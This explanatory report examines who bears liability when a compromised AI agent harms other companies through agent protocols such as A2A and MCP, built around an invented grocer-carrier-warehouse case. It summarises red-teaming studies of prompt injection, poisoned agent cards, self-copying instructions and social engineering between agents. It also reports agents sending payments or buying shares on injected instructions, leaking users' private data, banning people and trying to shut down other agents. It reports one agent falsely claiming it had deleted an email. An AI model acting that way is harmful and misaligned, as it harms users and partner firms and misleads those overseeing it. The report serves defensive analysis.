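# Accountability when harm spreads between AI agents built by different companies

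## How AI agents of different companies are connected, and who the parties are

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, use tools and act over several steps. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and some now let their agents exchange messages and tasks with agents that other companies built and run. If an attacker gains control of one of these agents, the others may act on whatever it sends them, and a company can lose money through an agent it has never heard of. Someone then has to decide which company is liable for the loss, to whom and for how much, using law that mostly predates AI agents.

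Different companies often supply different parts of an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the research organisation Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's AI Safety Institute, distinguishes the model, the harness and the scaffold. The model does the planning, the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input, and the scaffold gives the model its tools, memory and outside services. Together they run a loop of planning a step, taking it and observing the outcome. This loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot, which answers and then waits (Gradient Institute, *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*). If a supplier rejects a purchasing agent's order, the agent may try another quantity or another supplier before any employee looks at the matter. A false instruction can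 travel through the same loop, and the agent may have acted on it several times before a person notices.

### How one agent gives work to another

Agents of different companies need an agent protocol, a shared technical format for finding each other and exchanging tasks. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, connects agents to tools and data. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). Google introduced A2A, short for Agent2Agent, in April 2025 to let one agent give tasks to another. A2A's developers illustrate the difference with a car repair shop. A mechanic's agent reads fault codes from the shop's own diagnostic scanner through MCP, then uses A2A to ask the agent of a parts supplier, a separate business, whether a part is in stock. MCP connections also cross company lines when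 the tool belongs to an outside provider.

Suppose a grocer's purchasing agent is trying to book a refrigerated truck through a carrier's booking agent. The purchasing agent first fetches the carrier's agent card, a machine-readable file that describes the booking agent's skills, address and login requirements. The card is usually stored at a fixed location on the carrier's web domain. Version 1.0 of the A2A specification does not require the card to name the company that provides the agent or to carry a digital signature.

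To log in, the grocer obtains credentials from the carrier outside the protocol, and its purchasing agent attaches them to every request. Under the specification, the carrier's server must check them each time, but the carrier decides what a logged-in caller may do. The purchasing agent then sends its message, which can hold text, files or structured data. The booking agent may answer a simple question at once. Otherwise it opens a task with its own identification number, and the task moves through a fixed set of states, such as "submitted", "working", "completed" and "failed". The booking agent returns the result, such as a booking confirmation, as an "artifact".

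If the booking agent needs help, it can call tools through MCP or delegate part of the work to yet another company's agent, with a new card, login and task. Each point at which an agent passes on a task, a message or data is a handoff, and the series of handoffs from the first request to the final action is a delegation chain. Requests can also travel back up the chain. An agent that needs permission for something can put its task on hold and ask the agent that delegated to it, which can do the same with the agent above it. The specification recommends sending the resulting credentials through a separate secure channel, because credentials inside the messages would be exposed to every agent along the way.

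According to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), an agent that calls another agent learns nothing of its tools, memory, model or internal plan. The caller gets only a card, a task number, the states the task passes through and any result. This lets companies cooperate without opening their systems to each other, but it also leaves the evidence scattered across several firms after an incident. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has moved in a similar direction. According to its *Overview* (2026), every request now stands alone, and a server must not infer anything from earlier requests. Optional fields exist for tracing a series of calls, but a company that leaves them empty has to rely on its own logs to show which calls belonged together.

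It is unclear how much work AI agents already delegate to other companies' agents. More than 150 organisations support A2A, and enterprises put it into production within its first year, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) count close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits. But when Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare, and that the agents companies put in front of outsiders mostly had narrow jobs and strict limits. They consulted only a selection of firms and may have missed early adopters. Still, their findings are probably a better guide to ordinary practice than counts of supporters and downloads, which are a poor measure of how many agents hand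 real work to another company's agent. Firms still seem to be building towards long delegation chains across companies.

### Why a protocol is not a contract

A2A's specification defines the format of messages and the errors a server returns. It doesn't cover price, warranties that an answer is correct, or who bears the loss if an answer is wrong. Its rule that a server "MUST" check credentials is a condition for conforming to the specification. A carrier that skips the check has built a faulty implementation, but it has broken a promise to the grocer only if the two companies signed an agreement requiring the check.

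An agent card doesn't have to require a login, so two agents can exchange tasks even if their owners have agreed on nothing. If the carrier's card does require one, the grocer has to get credentials from the carrier. That is a natural time for the two companies to settle terms, though the protocol doesn't require them to.

### An invented example

The parties in the following fictional case serve as examples for the whole subject. A carrier runs a booking agent built by an outside vendor. An attacker sends the carrier a document containing a prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. The compromised booking agent next exchanges messages with a grocer's purchasing agent, built by a different vendor, and passes on false instructions to send payments to a new bank account and store chilled goods at a higher temperature. The purchasing agent accepts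 both instructions, pays into the attacker's account, and forwards the storage instruction to the agent of a warehouse that keeps food for the grocer.

| Who bears the loss | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Grocer | False payments | $0.6m |
| Grocer | Lost business | $1.5m |
| Grocer | Investigation and notices | $0.3m |
| Warehouse | Its own stock spoiled | $0.4m |
| Warehouse | Lost business | $0.5m |
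| Shopper | Illness from spoiled food | $20,000 |

The grocer loses $2.4m in total and the warehouse loses $0.9m. The type of loss matters because courts treat spoiled goods and a sick customer differently from money a business failed to earn.

The carrier has separate contracts with its vendor and the grocer. The warehouse has a contract only with the grocer, not with the carrier, whose agent started the trouble, or with the vendor that built that agent. The shopper bought food from the grocer and hasn't dealt with any of the other companies.

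### The parties and what they can see

The carrier, the grocer and the warehouse are deployers, meaning that each runs an agent for its own business. The carrier is also the originating company, because its agent was the first to go wrong, and the grocer and the warehouse are receiving companies. The grocer's position is awkward because its agent both received the harm and passed it on. A deployer decides what its agent is for, which data and bank accounts the agent can reach, which outside agents it may deal with and when an employee has to approve an action. The deployer can read its own agent's logs if it kept them, but it cannot look inside anyone else's agent.

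An agent vendor builds the agent and sells or licenses it. In the example, the carrier's vendor chose the harness, the tools and the default permissions, and could have made the booking agent ask for confirmation before sending out new bank details. How much a vendor sees of the agent after delivery depends on the arrangement. Reid and colleagues describe suppliers that run agents as a service, often with engineers who tailor the agent from inside the customer's organisation. Such a vendor may know more about the agent than the deployer does, while one that only delivers the software may see nothing after that.

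Each agent runs on a model trained by a company called the model developer. That training affects how likely the model is to mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. If the developer also hosts the model, it can see the text going in and out. It does not decide whether a given agent may move money. Two vendors may well build on the same model, and then the carrier's and the grocer's agents can have the same weakness.

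The protocol body maintains the shared format. For both A2A and MCP, this is the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation that took over A2A in August 2026. It has more than 250 members, and its main backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The foundation can change the specification, but messages run directly between the companies' servers, so the foundation sees none of them and could not have stopped the false instructions.

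The attacker controls the poisoned document and is most to blame, but often can't be found or has no money to pay, so the companies end up in dispute with one another. The shopper, at the far end of the chain, controls nothing in it and may not know that any agent helped store the food.

These roles are harder to assign when several companies' agents work together than when there is a single agent. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that current thinking about liability assumes one developer who builds a system, one deployer who integrates it and one user who directs it. When a coordinating agent picks other companies' agents while it works, no person has chosen that combination, and a deployer may not know which agents acted on its behalf. The invented example is simpler because the grocer knows which carrier and warehouse it works with, and the difficulty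 is in the messages their agents exchanged.

### Three settings

The rules that companies share determine which of them can act on a bad handoff between their agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

Under "singular governance", one organisation governs every agent. It sets all the permissions, can read all the logs and can switch the whole system off. Under "federated governance", several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they either negotiate or take from an intermediary, such as a marketplace. Each organisation still governs its own agents but has no direct access to the others'. In "open environments", agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A company there has to distrust the agents it meets and check each interaction. Any shared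 rules come from standards that participants adopt voluntarily.

The carrier, the grocer and the warehouse do not fit cleanly into any of these. No single company governs all three agents. Each link in the chain is covered by a contract, unlike in an open environment, but no common rules bind the carrier and the warehouse to each other. The warehouse therefore has no agreed right to demand the carrier's logs or to make the carrier disconnect its agent. This arrangement may prove common, because businesses often buy services through one contract at a time.

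Reid and colleagues also say that each agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its actions. This is a principle of good management. A company can follow it for every agent it runs without promising anything to outsiders, and the law determines whether an outsider can collect money.

### Routes to liability

A claimant has to bring its claim against a person or a company, since an agent owns nothing and cannot be sued. In California, a statute in force since 1 January 2026, AB 316, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan objects that the statute does not settle which of several companies in a chain should pay. To establish that, a claimant has to use one or more of four routes.

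Under contract law, a company that breaks a promise has to compensate the party it made the promise to. As a rule, only the parties to a contract can sue on it, so the grocer can sue the carrier for breach of contract but the warehouse cannot.

Under negligence law, a company that fails to take reasonable care must compensate those it harms if it owed them a duty of care. The claimant doesn't need a contract with the company, but courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence claims.

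Under product liability law, the maker or seller of a defective product is responsible for injury or property damage the defect causes, often even without proof that they were careless. The shopper's illness is the kind of harm this law typically covers, but whether an agent counts as a product is disputed.

A statutory duty is a specific requirement that a legislature places on a company, such as protecting personal data or reporting a security incident. A company that breaches the duty can face a penalty from a regulator and, where the statute allows it, a claim by the people harmed.

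## How harm passes from one company's agent to another's

A company bringing any claim has to show how the harm reached it. The grocer in the fictional case would need to prove that the new bank details came from the carrier's booking agent. The warehouse would need to trace the wrong storage temperature back through the grocer's agent to the carrier.

Most of the known routes exploit a language model's inability to reliably tell which parts of its input to obey. The model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of outside messages as a single stream of text. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that the problem compounds between agents because one agent's output becomes another's input. By the time a false instruction reaches a second company, it can look like a routine message from a known partner.

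An investigator can often tell the routes apart by where the harmful content sat and what it left in the logs.

| Route | Where the harmful content sits | What the logs may show |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A request or reply from another agent | An action right after the message that has nothing to do with the task |
| Agent card | The description an agent reads before it delegates | Data going to an unfamiliar address before the task begins |
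| Long conversation | Extra questions and requests between the first request and the final answer | Many exchanges for a simple task, some of them off the subject |
| Shared content | A document or forum that several agents read | A change in behaviour after someone edited the source |
| Self-copying instructions | A message that asks its recipient to pass it on | Similar messages going out to other agents within minutes |
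| Plain error | A wrong statement in an otherwise normal answer | No suspicious instruction, only a false fact that later steps relied on |

### Messages and the agents in between

The carrier's agent used the simplest route, putting false instructions in an ordinary message. Such a message is harder to trace when an agent in the middle rewrites it. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents each acted for a person. The agents, which ran on several of OpenAI's GPT models, posted in a shared forum, sent each other direct messages and traded goods. They had weeks of history when the tests began.

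In one test, the attacker asked an intermediary agent to welcome a target agent as a newcomer and report back on it. The intermediary wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the request, and over five messages the target disclosed its user's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. The messages the target received contained no trace of the attacker. A company whose agent was targeted this way could identify the intermediary's owner and might well sue, although that owner knew nothing about the request either.

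An intermediary can also do harm by forwarding something unchanged. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, built a small system from the official A2A demonstration software, with versions for travel, healthcare and finance. A host agent took requests from a user and passed work to three remote agents. In one attack, the user's request contained a link to a resource inside a remote agent's private network. The host passed it on, and the remote agent opened the link with its own access rights and sent back what it found. In another, a malicious remote agent returned a document containing a hidden script, and the host forwarded the document to the user.

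Both attacks succeeded in every trial, but the researchers counted the script attack as a success once the marked document came back, whether or not any script ran. They also tested the attacks on demonstration software, which a careful company would harden before using it for real work.

Nobody had compromised the host agent in either attack. Li and colleagues conclude that an agent should protect its peers as well as itself, for instance by refusing links to internal addresses and stripping scripts from documents. On that view, the warehouse in the fictional case can argue that the grocer's agent should have checked the storage instruction before passing it on.

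### Agent cards

A poisoned agent card can cause harm before two agents exchange any tasks. In March 2026, Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* described a simulated hotel booking in which the host agent had collected the cards of the available remote agents and gave them all to its model along with the guest's request. One card's description contained hidden instructions. The model's plan first sent the guest's name, travel details and payment card to an address the attacker controlled, then delegated the booking as usual, so a guest might not have noticed anything wrong.

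Keysight's demonstration shows that the route exists, but not how often the attack would work against a company's real system. Keysight gives no success rate, and it sells a product that simulates the attack.

Li and colleagues measured a related problem, in which an attacker publishes a card that imitates a genuine one. They offered an agent one genuine card and ten altered copies. Across several models, the agent failed to pick the genuine card in about 82% of trials. Choosing at random would fail about 91% of the time, so the models did little better than chance. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

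A card can also be genuine but incomplete. Li and colleagues placed one agent with undeclared functions among honest ones, and the system never detected it. The system's average score on ordinary healthcare tasks fell from 0.872 to 0.595, with smaller falls in travel and finance. A company could see this kind of drop in performance for months and attribute it to a mediocre agent.

### Long conversations

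A2A lets two agents keep talking while a task is open, which gives a malicious agent time to adapt. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the danger in 2025 with a user's financial assistant and a malicious research assistant that supplied it with market news.

When the user asked for news, the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant, which asked a series of harmless-looking questions before delivering any news. The financial assistant's answers revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In a second demonstration, the research assistant added its own requests, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had never ordered. The user still received the news summary, which is all an ordinary chat window would have shown, but the financial assistant's log recorded every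 step in between.

Unit 42's demonstrations were proofs of concept. It gives no success rate and had not seen the technique in real attacks. It stresses that A2A has no flaw, since any protocol that retains earlier messages would allow the same thing. The risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents and greatest when the agents belong to different companies, which is the situation A2A was designed for. A claim against the protocol body therefore looks weak, and the companies that decided what their agents could do at a partner's request seem more likely to be responsible.

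### Shared content

Harm can pass between agents without a handoff if both read the same document. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers probed a group of agents in a laboratory for two weeks. Six agents, with several owners, had their own email accounts, stored files and chat access. They ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model.

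A researcher persuaded an agent they did not own to help write a set of rules for its chat server. The agent kept a link to the rules in its memory, but the rules were on an outside website where the researcher could still edit them. The researcher later added invented holidays, each with its own rules of behaviour, and the agent followed these rules when someone reminded it of the date. It tried to get other agents to shut down, and removed people from the server after the researcher added a list of banned members. Without being asked, it then sent the link to another agent and explained the rules.

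The laboratory's agents were not commercial products, and the study aimed to find out whether such failures occur at all, not how often. But companies often share documents. If the grocer and the carrier both relied on an online delivery manual, anyone who could edit it could influence both agents. The agents' message logs would show nothing unusual, so an investigator would need the manual's edit history.

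### Instructions that copy themselves

In a "prompt infection", a term Lee and Tiwari introduced in 2024, an agent receives an injected instruction to do something harmful and to include the same instruction in what it sends to the next agent. The instruction spreads much like a computer worm, but it doesn't require a programming error in any of the machines.

Microsoft Research tested an attack that spreads between agents on its internal platform. The attacker sent a single message to one agent, describing a game in which each player hands over private wallet data and brings in another player. All six agents in the test group complied. The message returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The people whose agents were infected paid for the more than 100 language model calls it used.

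Six agents are too few to show how far such a message would travel in a large network. All six belonged to one company's test platform, where a shared directory made the next target easy to find. Between companies, login requirements would probably slow the message down, but each agent would have working credentials for its regular partners.

Agents sometimes resist such attacks. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast harmful instructions to others. The researcher encoded the text, put it in an image and added fake signs of authority, but the agent refused each time. On Microsoft's platform, a few agents began to post warnings, and other agents later repeated the language of one widely read post when they refused attacks that had worked before. Framing may partly explain why some attacks work and others fail, since a game sounds more innocent than an emergency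 broadcast. A company can't assume that its agent will refuse because another one did.

A message can tie up a partner's system without copying itself. Li and colleagues sent some requests that made agents pass a task back and forth endlessly, and others that opened many tasks and left them waiting for an answer. Both kinds disrupted service in every trial. A company attacked this way would mostly lose business rather than data or property.

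### Errors accepted as fact

An agent can harm another company even when there is no attacker. Reid and colleagues point out that language models fabricate answers and often misstate how confident they are. A receiving agent may have no independent way to check what it reads. If the grocer's agent had misread a delivery note and given the warehouse the wrong temperature, the warehouse would have lost the same $0.4m of stock.

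Shapira and colleagues saw agents report that they had finished a task when they had not. One agent told a researcher that it had deleted a confidential email, but it had only reset its own mail program, and the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. An agent at another company that received such a report would probably treat the job as done.

A false statement can also gather support as it spreads. Microsoft's researchers had one agent post an invented accusation against another and prompted a few more to back it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which added false details of their own. In another test, three fake accounts contacted an agent about a supposed audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents asked for confirmation before handing over private information, but the attacker controlled everyone they could ask.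 A company whose agent checks a claim with other agents should therefore ask whether those agents' information comes from separate sources.

These last two tests involved deliberate lies. None of the experiments set out to measure how often an agent accepts another's honest mistake, so honest mistakes are the route with the least evidence. They may still be the most common route, because they don't require an attacker.

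A plain error also changes the legal dispute, because no company can blame a criminal or argue that an outsider broke the chain of causation. The companies instead dispute whether someone promised that the information was right or should have checked it.

### Attempts and flaws outside the laboratory

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gave researchers their first large view of agents with different owners reading each other's posts. In *Risk Assessment Report*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) examined 19,802 posts from roughly the first 72 hours and found that 506 of them (2.6%) contained instructions aimed at agents that might read them. A single account wrote 60 of these, nearly all duplicates, asking readers to upvote a post and follow certain accounts. Riegler and Gautam did not establish that any agent obeyed the instructions.

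Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that used an emotional story to draw agents to its other posts, which contained instructions for transferring cryptocurrency. Zenity did not verify that anyone lost funds, and it saw other agents warn against the posts.

Later results varied with what the researchers counted. *When Agents Talk* (2026) covered 228,684 posts over seventeen days and classed 18.28% of them as toxic, manipulative or malicious, a much wider category than prompt injection. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days and found that social engineering, meaning persuasion and deceit, made up 31.9% of attacks and prompt injection only 3.7%. This fits Microsoft's results, where an invented game and a fake audit were enough for attacks to succeed. A filter that checks only for hidden commands would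 miss many of these attacks.

Moltbook is weak evidence about business agents. People could tell their agents exactly what to post, and researchers quoted by The Decoder found the activity fully consistent with human-controlled automation. The agents also had no customers, contracts or orders to fill. Still, Moltbook shows that once agents with different owners can read each other's text, people will quickly try to exploit them.

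Google used AI agents to help manage the public code repository for its Agent Development Kit, software that many companies use to build their own agents. One agent sorted contributions from strangers. Another had greater powers and was supposed to start only when a trusted person called it. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report by the firm Pillar Security, showed that a stranger's contribution could make the sorting agent post a comment that started the more powerful one. This worked because the sorting agent posted from a trusted account.

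Lisichkin tested this chain in a replica of Google's setup, not in the live repository. An attacker could have used it to alter comments and fake an approval for malicious code, but a person would still have had to accept the code. Within days of the discovery, Google added new automation with a similar gap, which exposed an agent that wrote code and held long-lived credentials. Google removed the affected automation and confirmed a fix on 21 July 2026. It considered the impact limited because changes in the repository had to pass a further internal review before reaching its own codebase.

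Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The flaw was real and the system was in use, but Lisichkin does not report that an attacker successfully exploited it. Although both agents were Google's, other companies were at risk because malicious code in the kit could have ended up in agents they built with it.

Harm can also spread between agents through the computers they share. Google's Dialogflow CX, a platform for building chatbots, ran the custom code for all agents in a customer's project in one shared environment. According to SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026), researchers at the security firm Varonis found that an attacker who controlled one agent could take over all the others in the same project and leave almost no trace in the logs. Google patched the flaw between April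 and June 2026. In this case, too, the agents were under one customer's control.

None of this work documents a confirmed case in which an attacker compromised one company's agent and used it to harm a second company through the second company's own agent. AI systems have caused trouble between companies in other ways. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and in the Salesloft Drift breach of 2025, intruders used login tokens stolen from an AI chat service to enter its customers' systems. In Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents*, Dave Gerry, head of the security company Bugcrowd, predicts that attacks on companies' agents will become the most common kind of attack. Axios adds that many recent cases involved agents acting in unintended ways, not agents hacking each other.

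The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. Few companies let their agents coordinate closely with outsiders yet, so attackers have had few chances. An attack of this kind would also be hard to recognise, because each company sees only its own part of the chain.

### What companies could foresee and prevent

In negligence, a company is generally liable only for kinds of harm that a reasonable company in its position could have foreseen. Warnings about harm between agents have been public since 2024. Unit 42 demonstrated an unauthorised purchase in 2025, and in February 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted an academic who asked what would happen when agents like those on Moltbook managed financial transactions. In August that year, Reid and colleagues warned in government-commissioned advice that failures can emerge between different organisations' agents, beyond the reach of any single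 organisation's controls.

A company that connected a payment agent to outsiders in late 2026 would therefore struggle to argue that nobody could have expected a false instruction. An agent vendor would struggle most, since following security research is part of its business. A small grocer would have a better excuse, though it could have asked its vendor about the risk.

The defence can also argue that the harm was not foreseeable. Nearly all the evidence comes from demonstrations, and Unit 42 said it had not seen its attack in use. The false payment in the fictional case closely resembles the share purchase in Unit 42's attack, but no experiment ended in spoiled food or a sick shopper. Foreseeability will depend largely on how broadly a court describes the harm. "A false instruction that a partner's agent carries out" was foreseeable by 2026, while "food poisoning caused by a carrier's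 booking software" sounds remote.

Knowledge of a specific flaw is stronger evidence than general warnings. In May 2026, Lisichkin described a related weakness in another Google repository in *My Agentic Trust Issues*. Lisichkin then reported the Agent Development Kit flaws to Google on 2 and 5 June, so Google knew about these particular flaws from those dates. If an attacker had caused a loss in late June, a claimant could have asked why the automation was still running. Such private reports are likely to be among the first documents a claimant requests.

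Foreseeability matters most when a company could also have done something about the danger. Human approval for sensitive actions such as payments is the precaution that best fits the grocer's loss. Unit 42 recommends asking for it through a separate channel that the model can't influence. The separate channel matters because some agents on Microsoft's platform forwarded invented security alerts to their own users, and a person may approve a false payment if they see only the agent's account of it. Many businesses already phone a supplier before they accept new bank details. A grocer that stopped doing this when it introduced an agent would struggle to defend the decision.

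Other published precautions limit how far the harm can go:

- Microsoft Research advises companies to treat messages from other agents as untrusted, limit how often and how far agents can forward them, quarantine suspected outbreaks and record which agent sent what to whom.
- Lisichkin recommends giving each agent its own account with the fewest possible permissions, and making sure that a public-facing agent can't start a more powerful one without a check that injected text cannot forge.
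- Unit 42 suggests comparing each incoming instruction with the user's original request and ending the conversation if it strays too far.

Signed agent cards help against impostors. They would not have helped the grocer, because the false bank details came from the carrier's genuine agent.

There is much less evidence on how well these measures work. Li and colleagues tested one defence, Nvidia's filter for production systems, against four of their attacks. Requests for internal resources succeeded in 23% to 48% of trials, endless loops in 66% to 73%, floods of unfinished tasks in 85% to 91%, and hidden scripts in 91% to 94%. The researchers placed the filter between the user and the system, so a filter that inspected the messages between agents might do better. A company that bought such a filter and did nothing else could show that it had made an effort, but a claimant could cite published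 results in which most of the attacks succeeded.

The same publications can also count against the company that suffered the loss. Their advice to distrust messages from other agents applies to whoever receives the messages, so the carrier can cite it against the grocer. If the grocer let its agent change a supplier's bank details without asking anyone, a court may find the grocer partly at fault for the $0.6m in false payments.

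## Tying each agent to a company: protocols, identity standards and official guidance

A claimant who traces a false instruction to another agent still has to find the company that ran it, because nobody can sue the agent named on an agent card. Companies can easily establish who runs each agent before they let two agents connect, but after a loss, the company that ran the agent may be slow to come forward.

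### What to settle before agents connect

The grocer first needs to know which company runs the booking agent. It may be the carrier, or the carrier's vendor operating under the carrier's brand. A legal name and company registration number identify the company more reliably than a web domain, which any company in a corporate group might own.

The two companies also have to agree on what the agent may do and for whom. The carrier's agent might be allowed to offer trucks and confirm bookings for the carrier alone, but not to change bank details or act for subcontractors. The permission needs an end date, and each company needs a quick way to withdraw it, including someone who answers the phone at night. The Coalition for Secure AI's industry paper *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) covers similar topics, including delegation and the withdrawal of access.

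Many companies skip these steps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in August 2026 that people commonly let agents use their personal or company passwords. If the grocer's purchasing agent logs in as an employee, the records show that the employee changed the bank details. NIST's *Back to the Future* recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

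Long-lived keys cause a similar problem. An API key works like a password for software, and anyone who holds it can use it. If the carrier shared one key with three subcontractors, the grocer could not tell from its logs which of them had sent a request. NIST favours short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, each valid for only one recipient. It also points to methods that make a stolen token useless without a secret key held by its rightful owner.

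### Following one delegation

Suppose an employee of the grocer tells the purchasing agent to book a refrigerated truck for Tuesday, spend no more than $4,000 and let the warehouse know when the truck will arrive. Those limits may exist only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, while its login also lets it edit supplier records and send payments. The proof of what the employee authorised is then weak even before the agent contacts anyone.

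The purchasing agent then logs in to the carrier's server. The carrier can tell that the request comes from the grocer, but it learns nothing about the employee or the $4,000 limit unless the agent includes them in the request.

The compromised booking agent replies with a booking confirmation, new bank details and a new storage temperature. The carrier may decide which truck it sends, but it has no authority over the grocer's payment records or food temperature. All three items arrive as content from the same correctly identified server, and A2A has no standard field that separates what the carrier may decide from what it may only suggest.

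Finally, the purchasing agent logs in to the warehouse's server with the grocer's genuine credentials and passes on the temperature. The instruction looks authorised because the grocer owns the food, and the warehouse sees no sign of the carrier.

Specialists in access control know this problem well. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post on the site of the software vendor Permit.io, describes agent A calling agent B, which calls service C. C often receives B's credentials but not the original user's intentions or limits. According to NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, existing standards can handle a single step, but over several steps identity, accountability and the scope of permission can become disconnected from one another.

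OAuth, the most common standard for letting one service act on someone's behalf at another, offers a partial remedy. A 2020 extension called token exchange lets a token list the earlier actors in a chain. But the recipient must base its access decision on the current actor and treat the earlier ones as information only.

Even a complete list would probably have left out the carrier, because the list records who delegated authority to whom, and the carrier delegated nothing to the grocer. The carrier supplied text that the grocer's agent wrongly adopted as its own instruction. To connect the carrier to the spoiled food, the companies need a record of where each instruction's content came from, as well as proof of who was allowed to give the instruction.

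### What A2A and MCP require

The table compares version 1.0 of A2A with MCP, including MCP's revision of 28 July 2026. Both specifications use "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations a company can depart from with good reason, and "may" for options.

| Matter | A2A | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Login | A server must check every request against the login rules it declares, but it may declare none | Optional |
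| Identity of the other side | A card may name a provider and carry a signature; callers should check at least one signature before they trust a card | Clients that log in must look up the server's login service through published information |
| Delegated authority | Each server sets its own permissions; an agent can pause a task to request more | A token is meant for one server, which must check this |
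| Withdrawal | Agents should have a way to revoke credentials | Depends on the login service |
| Responsibility for harm | No rule | No rule |

The optional provider field in an A2A agent card does not reliably show which company runs the agent. A card that includes the field must give an organisation's name and web address, but the specification defines the provider only as the "service provider of the agent". The carrier could enter its own name or its vendor's, and nobody checks the entry.

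Login is optional in the Model Context Protocol because some tools, such as a public weather service, don't need it. If a server requires login, the protocol's security rules (Model Context Protocol, 2026) require the client to name that server when it requests a token. The server must check that the token was meant for it and must not pass the token on to another service. A dishonest tool provider therefore can't take the grocer's token and use it at the grocer's bank. But each new service receives a new token, which may contain nothing about the earlier steps.

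The July revision tightened other parts of the login process. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), clients must support two standard methods for finding out how a login service works. If a login service's response includes its name, clients must also check that name, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's website. This makes it harder for an attacker to substitute one login service for another, but it doesn't establish whether the company behind the service is honest or solvent.

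Revoking permission is the weakest part of both protocols. If the grocer learns that the carrier's agent is compromised, it can block new messages at once. But a request to cancel an A2A task may fail, and a task that the grocer's agent has already handed to the warehouse can continue. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, also warned of weak revocation across companies in a response to NIST, along with unsigned descriptions of agents and improvised lists of approved partners.

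In August 2026, API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations that published an agent card, but software that follows the specification could read only ten of the cards. A claimant who hopes to use an agent card as evidence may find that it is broken or missing.

These requirements could still matter in court. A requirement worded as "should" is evidence of what careful companies do, and a judge may ask why a company didn't follow it.

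### What a signature proves

A publisher signs an agent card by putting the text into a standard form and computing a signature with a secret key. A reader checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the card since it was signed. The Agentic AI Foundation calls an unsigned card "a suggestion" because a reader can't be sure the supposed publisher wrote it.

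A valid signature shows only that the signer held a particular key. A2A allows the signature to include a web address for fetching the public key, so an impostor could sign a false card and link to their own key. The grocer has to get the key from a source it already trusts, such as a signed contract or the carrier's established website. Similarly, many of the certificates that secure web connections confirm only that someone controls a domain, and a fraudster can register a domain that resembles the carrier's.

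A valid signature also does not show that the sender is uncompromised, and the carrier's hijacked agent would have passed every identity check. Signatures are still useful for accountability, because if the carrier had signed each message, it could not plausibly argue that an impostor had sent the bank details. It might argue that someone had stolen the key, but then it would have to explain how it had stored the key and when it noticed the theft. Whether the carrier is liable for what its genuine agent sent is a separate legal question.

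### Who governs the protocols

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and version 1.0 followed on 12 March 2026, according to *A2A Protocol*, an online reference. Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation when it launched in December 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both protocols, and each project's maintainers make the technical decisions.

The foundation has little power over the companies that use its specifications. Any company can download them and build an agent without joining, so the foundation cannot expel a careless carrier, inspect its systems or order it to compensate a warehouse. It could make signed cards compulsory in a later version, but a company could keep using the old version or ignore the rule. Pressure to comply would have to come from business partners who refused to connect.

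### NIST's work on agents

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. It creates no duties for companies. Its goal of interoperability covers, in principle, agents built by different companies, but it includes no rule for dividing a loss between those companies.

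A separate NIST centre for practical cybersecurity had already proposed a project on identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how companies should identify agents, whether an agent's identity should be tied to an organisation's boundaries, and how companies should issue and revoke keys. They published the draft on 5 February and accepted comments until 2 April. Galluzzo (2026), a co-author of the draft, reports in the conference session description *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses.

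The project is narrower than its title suggests. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *Shaping the future of AI security* that it does not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may. The first results are therefore likely to help the grocer most with controlling its own purchasing agent, less with judging the agent of a known partner such as the carrier, and least with judging a stranger's.

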